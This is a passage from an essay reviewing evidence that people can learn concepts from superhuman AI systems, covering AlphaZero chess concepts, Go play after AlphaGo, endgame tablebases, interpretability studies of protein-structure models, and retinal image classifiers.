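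Most of the unlabelled candidates were useless because they matched a familiar idea or applied to only one position. The first filter tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network's first choice in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions, and its score on the rest had to beat that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

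The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, then calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions it covers. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. A candidate passed if directions taken from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than an equal number taken from human games, for every number of directions. This removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

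The difference in rank is only modest evidence of new concepts. Schut and colleagues checked whether AlphaZero's games were simply more varied, and found that the raw boards had almost the same rank in both sets (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people). But the raw-board rank probably reflects little more than which pieces appear on which squares. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, there are only 768 such pairings, so both sets are close to the maximum. The check would miss unusual combinations of familiar pieces, which could still raise the rank deeper in the network. The grandmasters' games also show only what people played, which is less than what they know.

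### Four grandmasters and 103 puzzles

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom hold or have held a world title. Each worked at home on three or four concepts, which differed from player to player. They spent two hours solving a first set of puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and two hours solving a new set. Each set had four puzzles per concept, and nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

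| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth player's second score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16.

Every grandmaster improved, and because Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, neither set should have been easier on average. But the counts are small. The first grandmaster accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions, and the fourth gained only one. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The journal version gives this average a standard error of 0.12, which seems too low, since whole-puzzle changes in that pattern can't produce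 a standard error below about 0.3. Even with a standard error of 0.3, the gain is more than twice the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though less unlikely than the published figure implies.

A more serious problem is that the experiment had no control in which players spent the middle hour studying AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. The players may have learned something general, for instance that the answer tends to be a quiet move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, but argue that elite players look for unobvious ideas anyway. The student networks did have a control, and those that studied a concept beat those that studied random positions. But the networks that studied a concept also got better at random positions, so some of what they learned was general. A simple fix for the grandmaster experiment would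 be to teach each player two concepts and test each on those two and two others.

Matching AlphaZero's move may not show that a player has learned a concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose that move, unless their written comments gave the wrong reasons. That exception sensibly guards against lucky guesses, but AlphaZero's move isn't always the one a strong player should want. In one drawn ending, it forces the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that this was the worst practical choice, because other moves also draw and leave a human opponent room to go wrong. A player could score a point there by ignoring the chance of human error, as AlphaZero does, without becoming stronger. The scoring could also miss real learning, because after the lesson players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. A better measure would have been how much each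 chosen move worsened the player's position, which Vidulich and Tsang used for blitz games.

### One lesson, move by move

In the best-documented puzzle, the grandmaster brought White's bishop out to e3, its natural square. AlphaZero instead plays it to g5, inviting Black to drive it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The resulting position is the same as the grandmaster's, with the same side to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

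In one continuation, the players exchange knights in the center, and White's queen recaptures. Black's knight then jumps to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen. White takes the knight anyway, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White recaptures. By the usual count, White has given up nine points of material for six. White stands better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but has a losing position if the pawn is still on h7.

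After seeing these lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and added that the pawn on h6 would give White's own pawns a target. This player had solved none of the concept's four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The two solved puzzles didn't look much like the first. In one, a bishop move ties an enemy rook to defending a pawn before White switches to the other side of the board. In the other, a bishop moves to a better square and also stops a pawn advance. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common.

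Provoking a pawn move is an old idea. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess blog post, suggests that players often know the idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they miss one critical move in the variations. The example fits this explanation well. The case for playing the bishop to g5 first rests partly on a line eleven plies long that ends in the loss of a queen, and few people would follow it to the end without a reason to try. If this explanation is right, the grandmaster lacked calculation more than a concept, and the lesson worked by showing where calculation is useful.

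One of the failed lessons can be read in the same way. Its concept involved gaining space while a pawn behind. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. The grandmaster rejected the right pawn advance because a rook move seemed to keep Black's extra pawn safe, but AlphaZero had judged the rook to be misplaced on that square. Schut and colleagues attributed the failure to different priorities, since AlphaZero gives more weight than people do to space and active pieces, and less to material.

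### What "new" means here

Schut and colleagues suspect that such differences in weight explain much of what they found, and they trace these differences to habits people learn early. For example, players learn to get the king to safety quickly, but AlphaZero will leave its king in the center in return for more space. It will also move its queen away from an attack that looks promising and regroup on the other side of the board. One grandmaster studied AlphaZero's choice of a quiet pawn move over a sacrifice and called the choice "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

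A concept can pass the novelty filter even if all its parts are familiar. It can still be useful. "In positions like this, a pawn matters less than you think" applies to new cases, and a player who doesn't know it will lose games. But it belongs to the second of the three sources of superhuman ability that Schut and colleagues list, a new way of reasoning over knowledge people already have. The experiment gives little evidence that AlphaZero has a concept made up of nothing humans already know.

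Schut and colleagues reply that any description in words will resemble existing ideas, because words come from existing ideas, and that a truly new concept might need a new word. This is fair, but it means that no verbal description could count against a claim of novelty. The claim then depends on the comparison of activations, which has the weaknesses already described, and on whether people who have had the lesson do better than people who have only practiced.

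Some differences between AlphaZero's moves and a grandmaster's come from the conditions they play under rather than from what they know. AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent, doesn't tire and has no reason to finish a game quickly. People simplify won positions to avoid mistakes and complicate drawn ones so that their opponents will make mistakes. A grandmaster who declines AlphaZero's move for such a reason may still understand it.

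If neural engines had taught the chess elite a great deal, the quality of top-level play should have jumped. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) tested this with more than 11.6 million decisions by the top 20 players of each year from 1985 to 2021 and some comparison groups. Quality mostly rose at a steady rate, and the arrival of neural engines made no significant difference to the best players. Yet Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him a very different player in style. This is compatible with the study's result, since a player can change style without making fewer errors. The data also end only about three years after strong neural engines became freely available.

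### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a better place than chess to look for an effect, because chess professionals had trained with superhuman programs for nearly two decades before AlphaZero, while Go professionals had none until 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They compared the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after KataGo's choice, and subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100. If the player's move gives a 49% chance of winning and KataGo's gives 52%, the decision scores 97.

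The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before. That move had been coming later as the stock of recorded games grew, but after AlphaGo it began to come earlier. The new moves were also better. Before AlphaGo, a game's first new move was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60.

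The timing alone doesn't prove that the engines were responsible, but a natural experiment also suggests they were. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study of players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs. These players didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Over the same years, openings became more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied standard corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total before strong programs became public in 2017, and up to 37% afterwards. The most popular pattern after 2017 had almost never appeared before, and soon accounted for 18.7% of the total.

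Choi and colleagues also measured concentration by summing the squares of the patterns' shares. If $n$ patterns are equally common, this sum equals $1/n$. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if players had gone from choosing among 200 equally common patterns to 20.

The findings of more novelty and less diversity are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Shin and colleagues looked at the sequence of moves over the whole board, and Choi and colleagues looked at single corners. Players can combine the same few corner patterns in ways that nobody has tried. A pattern that was first played in 2017 can also have become common by 2019.

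### Copying and understanding

A professional who has memorized an engine's opening will play better moves without knowing why they are better. According to an article carried by Fanatical Futurist (2026), many professionals now handle the opening this way, and the real contest has moved to the middle of the game. Choi and colleagues also found that players now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which nobody can prepare. In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that move quality rose most early in the game, where memory helps most.

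Shin and colleagues tested whether memory could explain everything:

- About 60% of the moves in their data differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had left every recorded sequence, yet quality rose for moves 21 to 50 as well.
- Players also got better at answering an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.
- Adding 600,000 moves from engine games to the historical record, dated just before AlphaGo, hardly reduced the rise in novelty.

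Together these results make pure copying very unlikely. They are weaker evidence of understanding, because a player may have memorized an engine's second choice or the reply to a common mistake. The improvement in moves 21 to 50 is harder to explain by memorization, since it came in positions the players had almost certainly never seen. Something they had learned carried over to new cases, as a concept must. The data can't show whether the improvement came from one idea, many small corrections to old habits, or simply better positions to play from.

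The strongest players changed their play the most. In 2021 the ten most common corner patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. The programs recommend moves without explaining them, and Choi and colleagues infer that top players are better at working out the reasons. That is plausible, but top players may also prepare more thoroughly, and memorizing more moves would produce the same pattern.

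Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change in human play that would be hard to copy from a list of moves. They measured how much different parts of the board depend on one another. Their method treats each group of stones and each disputed area as a point in a network. KataGo estimates who will end up owning each part of the board, and the researchers add a stone at random to see how the estimates shift. Two points get a strong link if their estimates tend to shift together or in opposite directions, with adjustments for distance, size and how close a group is to capture.

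The overall tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which grows when many points have strong links. The tension is $w$ if two groups share a link of strength $w$ and nothing else is connected, and $2w$ if three groups all have links of strength $w$ to one another. In a high-tension position, a player can't settle one fight without affecting others.

Tension in professional games stayed roughly level from 1980 to 2007, began rising around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since settled above its old level. General improvement is unlikely to explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as skill increases. Beginners create it by crowding stones together in local fights. Modern professionals haven't copied the engines' simplest habits, since they play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than their predecessors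 did, while the varied tournament programs in the study do the opposite. Professionals seem to have learned to leave more local positions unresolved at once. Their error rate still climbs through the late middle game as the fights accumulate, while the programs' stays low.

The dates don't fit the paper's title well, though, because the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with Crazy Stone, an early program that used Monte Carlo tree search, but Crazy Stone was then much weaker than professionals, so they could have learned little from it. Some of the change probably came from people. Other evidence suggests that human play was already moving towards the engines' style. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero over 300 years of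 recorded games, with a steep increase from 2017. AlphaGo seems to have sped up this change, and some of the ideas people learned from it may be ones they would have reached later anyway.

People have also learned only part of what the programs know. Even top professionals don't understand all of the engines' moves, according to Michelle Kim's 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, quoted on a chess forum by towforce (2026). One professional said it was as if the program were "thinking in a higher dimension". *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human rating at no more than 3,900, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185. Under the Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Search accounts for a large part of that gap, and the ratings come from partly separate pools, so the gap doesn't measure how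 much people have left to learn from the programs.

### Perfect knowledge that nobody could learn

For chess endings with few pieces, a program works backwards from every checkmate and records in a table the result of every position and how far away the win is. Anyone with the table can play these endings perfectly by looking up each move. If stored knowledge were all that people lacked, a diligent expert should be able to master an ending by studying the table.

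The best-known attempt concerned the ending of two bishops against a knight, with no pawns. For more than a century, players believed that the side with the knight could usually draw by setting up a compact defense near a corner. In 1983 Ken Thompson, the builder of Belle, computed the whole ending and showed that the bishops generally win. The win can take as many as 66 moves, but under the usual rule a player may claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

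John Roycroft, a British specialist in chess endings, then tried to master the ending with the database's help. He could look up the best move in any position and practice against perfect defense. He came to understand some stages of the win, but never found a reliable method for the whole of it. For long stretches the bishops maneuver with no visible purpose before the knight is lost.

Five pieces can stand on 64 squares in about a billion ways, counting impossible and mirror-image positions. This is about 20,000 times the number of patterns Simon and his colleagues attributed to a chess master, so Roycroft couldn't have memorized the table. He needed a much shorter description that still gave the right moves. His failure doesn't show that no such description exists. The database could hardly have contained one, because the program that built it never had to generalize. AlphaZero's network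 had to generalize to play well in positions it had never seen, so it is a more promising place to look for compact ideas.

A clerk who checked the table's entries would be certain of the results, but Roycroft wanted to be able to win without the table, and checking the entries would not have taught him how.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, spent years trying to turn such tables into rules that people could use. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes a project that ran from 1986 to 1988 and combined work on chess endings with automatic concept formation. One of its methods was structured induction, in which an expert divides a problem into small questions and a program learns a short rule for each from examples. The rules form a hierarchy that a player can read. But the expert has to know where to divide the problem, and nobody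 knew this for the bishops' ending. In another method, inverse resolution, the program itself proposes new terms that would shorten its rules. Stephen Muggleton, who helped to develop this method, designed an early program so that a human expert judged whether each proposed term made sense.

In 1988 Michie also proposed three standards for machine learning. A system meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong standard if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the "ultra-strong" standard if it can teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data.

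The last clause is the hardest to satisfy, and the grandmaster experiment didn't satisfy it. Kramnik and the others learned from examples chosen by a machine, but nobody compared them with players who had studied other examples for the same length of time. The Korean army study did have a comparison group, but the players it compared with that group had gained access to a whole program and its analysis, so the study can't show that they learned any particular idea from the program.

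Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong standard in 2018 with a small problem about relationships between people. Participants couldn't work out the rule from examples, but they could apply it correctly after reading the definition a program had learned. A later experiment by Muggleton's group, with simple two-player games, found that rules helped people when they could carry them out in their heads. People given rules that were too complex played worse than those who had learned without help. Even a correct and complete set of rules for the two bishops could therefore fail Michie's test if it took too many steps to apply at the board.

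## What protein-structure models and other scientific predictors have learned

Chess and Go professionals could learn from engines because they already played the game well. Nobody can predict the shapes of proteins with comparable skill. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue and write the 20 kinds of amino acid as letters. The task is to predict the position of every atom from the string of letters.

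People can't work out a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence by eye. If each residue could take only three positions relative to its neighbor, a chain of 300 would have about 10^143 possible shapes, and residues 200 places apart in the chain may touch once it folds. Biologists therefore found shapes by experiment, most often by crystallizing the protein and measuring how it scatters X-rays, which could take months or years. "Superhuman" is an odd word for the performance of DeepMind's AlphaFold2, because people could hardly do this task without a computer, and the rivals it beat to win the CASP14 prediction contest in 2020 were other research groups' programs.

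The closest thing to a human baseline is Foldit, an online game that researchers at the University of Washington released in 2008. Players pull and twist a protein, and a program called Rosetta scores each shape by its estimated energy. In a 2010 test on ten proteins, the best players beat Rosetta's automatic search on five. They were especially good at large rearrangements that worsen the score before improving it. A year later, players took ten days to model an enzyme from a monkey virus well enough for crystallographers to solve its structure, which they had failed to do for more than a decade. But the players relied on Rosetta's energy calculations, so their results show how well people can steer a search rather than how well they can predict a shape unaided. Since 2021, Foldit players have been able to request AlphaFold predictions for the proteins they design.

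### How related sequences reveal contacts

AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution. Suppose residue 12 of a protein has a positive charge, residue 48 has a negative one, and the two attract each other in the folded shape. A mutation that makes residue 12 negative will usually harm the protein unless another makes residue 48 positive. Related proteins in other species therefore tend to have opposite charges at these two positions, though either one can be the positive one. If each position is positive in half of 100 related proteins, chance alone would produce opposite charges in about 50 of them. If 95 have opposite charges, the two residues probably touch.

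Correlations like this can mislead because residues that don't touch can also vary together. If residue 12 touches 48 and 48 touches 90, then 12 and 90 will be correlated even without a contact between them. If each contact produces a correlation of 0.5, the indirect correlation is 0.25. Before AlphaFold, biologists already corrected for this with a linear model that inverts the table of covariances to find the direct links that would explain all the correlations at once. In this example, it finds no direct link between 12 and 90. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, ran a model of this kind on 1,431 proteins. Of the contacts it ranked highest between residues far apart in the chain, 67% were real on average, so a simple method devised by people can already predict many contacts correctly.

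AlphaFold2 builds on the same idea:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with one protein per row and one position per column.
2. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of residues. A chain of 300 has 44,850 pairs.
3. A network of 48 blocks updates both tables. Columns that change together affect the entry for that pair, and "triangle" steps compare each pair with every third residue. If residues 12 and 48 are 5 angstroms apart and 48 and 90 are 6 apart, then 12 and 90 can be at most 11 apart. (An angstrom is a ten-millionth of a millimeter.)
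4. A separate module turns the pair table into three-dimensional coordinates.
5. The program feeds the result back in and repeats the process, which its developers call recycling.

Researchers agree on these steps because DeepMind designed them. They disagree about what the network learned to do within them.

### A learned sense of energy

A protein tends to settle into a shape with low free energy. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) argue that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function and uses related sequences mainly to choose where to start searching for the lowest-energy shape. To test this, they gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and a candidate shape, but no related sequences, and checked how confident its output was. AlphaFold then had no correlations across related sequences to use, so if its confidence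 tracks the candidate's quality, it must be relying on something it learned in training.

AlphaFold's confidence tracked the quality of structures. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) reports that this measure picked out the right structures from varied candidates for 283 proteins. Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that AlphaFold can assess the quality of a shape without evolutionary data but still needs that data to find the best shape.

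But a network can produce a score that behaves like energy without having learned any physics. The training set of OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold2, has more than 130,000 protein chains. A network trained on that many real proteins could rate a new shape by how closely it resembles them, as an experienced crystallographer can spot a bad model without calculating anything. To find out whether a network has learned physics or relies on resemblance, researchers need cases where the two would give different scores.

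### Pairs of fragments

Zhang and colleagues found one such case in protein variants with a piece missing, which cells can make by splicing a gene's message differently. One variant of human myoglobin lacks two of the normal protein's helices, or coiled sections. AlphaFold2 and two other programs predicted that the rest would keep its usual shape to within about 1 angstrom. That shape would expose water-avoiding residues that the missing helices normally cover, so the real variant would more likely unfold. The programs made similar errors on many of the 18 variants in the test. However, nobody has measured the shapes of these variants, so the judgment that the predictions are wrong rests on a strong expectation about how the proteins would fold.

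One of the programs, ESMFold, builds on ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in hidden residues in millions of protein sequences, with no structures in its training data. ESMFold adds a "folding trunk" that turns ESM-2's activations into a structure without using a table of related sequences. ESM-2 does better on proteins with many relatives in its training data, which suggests that it has stored the evolutionary evidence that AlphaFold looks up, rather than learned how a single chain folds.

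To extract what ESM-2 had stored, Zhang and colleagues changed each residue of a protein to each of the 20 amino acids and recorded how the model's predictions shifted at every other position. For a chain of 256 residues, this means 5,120 altered sequences. If changing position $i$ to amino acid $a$ shifts the score of amino acid $b$ at position $j$ by $J_{iajb}$, the strength of the link between the two positions is, before a correction for background noise,

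$$c_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J_{iajb}^2}$$

Eighty percent of the contacts ranked highest by this measure were real, compared with 67% for the linear model. The individual numbers also resembled the linear model's, and the resemblance was closer in larger versions of ESM-2.

They also tested whether ESM-2 needs to recognize the whole protein to predict contacts. They hid everything except two segments of 11 residues that the model had predicted to touch, then gradually revealed more. For segments close together in the chain, the model recovered half the contacts once about 16 neighboring residues on each outer side were visible. Revealing neighbors was about three times as effective as revealing the same number of residues at random. In a starch-binding protein, the model predicted no contact between two helices with 13 neighbors visible on each side and full contact with 14. ESM-2 seems to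 have learned that certain pairs of fragments usually lie side by side, and to need enough of both fragments to recognize the pair.

The size of the model fits this account. Storing statistics for every pair of positions in 20,000 protein families, with an average length of 256, would take about

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{256^2}{2} \times 20^2 \approx 262 \text{ billion}$$

numbers. If each residue has only four contacts worth storing, the total falls to about 4 billion, and ESM-2 stops improving much at around 3 billion parameters. The match is only to an order of magnitude, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the model also recognizes whole folds.

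A fragment pair that recurs in different protein families is a statistical pattern, but it helps with new proteins, as a concept must help with new cases. The closest human parallel is a chess master's store of chunks. Anyone could understand a single pair, such as "these two stretches of sequence usually touch". The estimate above implies about ten million such pairs, 200 times the number of chunks that Simon and his colleagues attributed to a master.

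### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins can switch between two quite different folds. Chakravarty and colleagues used 92 of these to test whether AlphaFold had memorized structures. If AlphaFold had learned protein energies accurately, it should find both folds, since experimenters have observed both. They generated more than 280,000 predictions with AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3, using several methods, including two meant to produce alternative shapes. These predictions captured both folds for 32 proteins, or 35%, although most of the structures were probably in the training data. For seven proteins outside the training data, about 280,000 more predictions captured the alternative fold of only one.

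Lack of evidence doesn't explain most of the failures. An earlier analysis had found evolutionary signs of both folds among the related sequences for 56 of the 92 proteins, yet AlphaFold2 missed a fold in 35 of those 56.

Memory explains some of the successes. The end section of the bacterial protein RfaH forms helices when attached to the rest of the protein, but beta sheets on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold2 only this section's amino-acid sequence, without related sequences or recycling (feeding the model's output back in to refine it). All 25 predictions were helical, which matches a structure probably in the training data but contradicts the experiment on the isolated section.

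They also repeated Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking test on fold switchers, and AlphaFold2 picked the more stable fold half the time, no better than chance. This is weaker evidence against a learned energy function than it sounds, because the two natural folds of one protein may differ very little in energy. A fairly good approximation could still rank them wrongly while easily rejecting the badly misfolded candidates in the original test. The RfaH result is stronger evidence, because a model that approximates energy reasonably well shouldn't err so consistently toward a structure in its training data. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026, reports that newer models still tend to predict a single dominant shape.

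### Spoiling the chemistry

AlphaFold3 and similar "co-folding" models also predict how a protein binds a small molecule, such as a drug. On one benchmark, AlphaFold3 placed about 81% of molecules within 2 angstroms of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier program. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether such predictions depend on the chemistry that holds the molecule in place.

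Masters and colleagues' main example was ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, bound to a human enzyme. Positively charged residues in the enzyme's pocket attract ATP's negatively charged tail. They replaced all 11 residues that touch ATP in three different ways. The first version used glycine, which has almost no side chain and so removes most of the attraction. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket, and the third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity. All four models tested still predicted ATP in its original place after the glycine changes. Two predicted it entirely inside the pocket even when phenylalanine filled the space, and some predictions had overlapping atoms.

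Physical simulations, used as a standard for comparison, put the probability of finding ATP in the pocket at 61% for the normal enzyme, 42% after the glycine changes and 0% after either of the others. The glycine result is therefore weak evidence against the models, because ATP would often stay there anyway, but the phenylalanine result is a serious failure. The simulations also cast doubt on one apparent success. When Masters and colleagues added a single methyl group to a glucose molecule in another enzyme, a model called Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket at once. They took this as the expected response, but in their simulation the altered glucose stayed bound 81% of the time.

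They then repeated the three kinds of replacement on 285 protein–molecule pairs with AlphaFold3. More than half of the positions that AlphaFold3 had predicted correctly stayed the same after each change. This may be partly because a search for relatives of the altered protein will probably return the same sequences and similar known structures as before, so the model gets nearly the same evidence. The failure also extends beyond deliberately altered proteins. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that the accuracy of current models strongly depends on how similar a new case is to their training data.

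Memory of whole structures can't explain everything these models do, however. In May 2026 the research organization Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, a successor to ESMFold, and used it to design new proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. Depending on the target, 36–88% of the small designs bound in laboratory tests, as did 15–29% of the designs based on antibodies. The designs had little similarity to any sequence in public databases. Biohub calls the system a "world model" that has internalized the rules of protein biology. The hit rates show that the system generalizes, but recombining a large stock of fragment pairs might produce the same rates.

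### Charge and distance inside the networks

Studies of the models' activations provide somewhat more evidence that they use physics. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, examined ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, a model similar to AlphaFold3. They found a direction in the activations that separates positively from negatively charged residues. In pairs of neighboring helices, they then pushed the activations of one helix towards positive and those of the other towards negative, without changing the amino-acid sequence. In all three models, this could turn the helices into a hairpin, a shape in which two strands lie side by side. In ESMFold, pushing both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge moved them about 10 angstroms further apart on average.

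The pushes worked best in the early blocks. In later blocks, Lu and colleagues could read the distance between two residues from the pair table with a simple probe ($r^2$ of about 0.9), and changing the activations along the probe's direction also produced hairpins. In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) tracked these distances through OpenFold's 48 layers. A probe's $r^2$ for the final distances rose from 0.50 to 0.83 by layer 18, stayed level until layer 33, then rose to 0.93. By layer 9, the distances were already accurate enough to reconstruct the protein's overall fold.

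So in these models, as in nature, opposite charges attract and like charges repel. But natural hairpins often have opposite charges on facing strands, and a network could learn that association from examples without learning a general law. The result is also compatible with the ATP experiment, because charge can influence a prediction even if evidence from related sequences usually outweighs it.

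Lu and colleagues also copied activations from one model into another after a simple conversion. Copying a hairpin's pair activations into ESMFold produced a hairpin in up to 22% of cases when the activations came from ESMFold itself, 15% when they came from OpenFold and 10% when they came from Boltz-1. Buckner suggested telling real patterns from artifacts by looking for the same feature with very different methods. The copying experiment is a partial test of this kind, because the models differ in design but learned from many of the same experimental structures. The quantities the models share are charge and distance, which any biochemist would have listed in advance.

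### Features with and without names

Lu and colleagues chose which properties to look for, but sparse autoencoders can find features without anyone specifying them in advance. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied them to ESM-2 and found up to 2,548 features per layer that strongly correlate with known biology. Together, these features cover up to 143 concepts from protein databases, such as binding sites and common structural patterns. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) extended the method to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 that ESMFold uses. Without changing the protein's sequence, they made ESMFold predict a shape with more of its surface exposed to water by strengthening chosen features.

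In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the folding trunk, the part of ESMFold that works out the shape. They obtained 8,567 active features and had a language model name each one from the residues or pairs that activate it most. Of the features from the pair table, 91% described geometry, such as two strands pairing or two residues from distant parts of the chain meeting. They then traced which features influence which others across the trunk, and judged that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links. In one supported link, a feature for leucine influences a feature for contact between distant residues. This is consistent with leucine's tendency to be buried inside a protein, where distant parts of the chain meet.

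One of the links they rejected ran from a feature for glycine and histidine to a feature for disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form. A link like this could reflect unknown biology, but it could also come from a mislabeled feature or a tracing error. Only an experiment on real proteins could show that it was a discovery.

It's hard to say how many features match no known concept. Simon and Zou's count depends on what databases label, so a feature may go unmatched even if it represents something biologists understand well. Liu and colleagues' method can undercount unmatched features, because a language model asked to name a feature will nearly always supply a name. They checked the names against information they had withheld, and these checks support the broad categories more than the exact wording.

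None of these studies turned an unmatched feature into a laboratory-confirmed discovery. Simon and Zou came closest. They found that a feature for a known sequence pattern was active on a protein whose database entry didn't mention the pattern, and a second database confirmed that the protein has it. This filled a gap in the records but didn't add a new concept. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found features with no known function that help predict properties such as heat resistance, and suggested that these features could reflect unknown mechanisms.

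### Reading sex from a photograph of the eye

In another field, a network's unexpected ability did lead to a finding that people could learn. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had looked at such photographs for more than a century without knowing that they contained information about a person's sex.

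In a study published in 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues at the University of British Columbia looked for the differences between male and female eyes. They trained their own network, studied heat maps of the areas that seemed to influence its answers, and listed 14 possible differences. Nine held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those held up in a third. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic nerve was also darker.

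Heat maps can be unreliable, as Kim's experiments with scrambled networks showed. Delavari and colleagues used them only to come up with ideas, which they then tested by taking measurements in new photographs. They then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had scored at chance level before the training. Afterward, their scores rose far more than chance could explain.

For a few years, this was a reasonable candidate for a concept that only machines had. It turned out to consist of differences in length, number and darkness that people could have measured but had no medical reason to look for. The five differences may not account for all of the network's accuracy, and the rest might be harder to teach. To meet Michie's ultra-strong standard, the trained doctors would also have to outperform doctors who had spent the same time studying labelled photographs.

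The retinal problem was unusually easy to investigate because the answer was a single yes or no, patients' records supplied it, and the relevant differences were visible in a flat image. Protein structure is harder to investigate because a protein's shape has thousands of coordinates and the evidence for it is spread over more sequences than anyone could read.

### Checking a prediction without following it

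Researchers first check an AlphaFold prediction by looking at the model's own confidence score, pLDDT, rather than by working through its 48 blocks. The model learned to estimate how well the distances around each residue would agree with an experimental structure, and it reports this estimate as a score from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means the path of the chain is probably right, and one above 90 means the prediction should agree closely with experiment.

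Confident predictions are still fairly often wrong in fine detail. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with X-ray data and found that about 10% of residues with confidence scores above 90 were more than 2 angstroms out of place. A 300-residue protein that scored above 90 throughout would have about 30 such residues on average, and the scores wouldn't show which ones. Errors of this size may not matter to someone who only wants to know the protein's general shape, but they can determine whether a drug designed to fit a pocket will bind.

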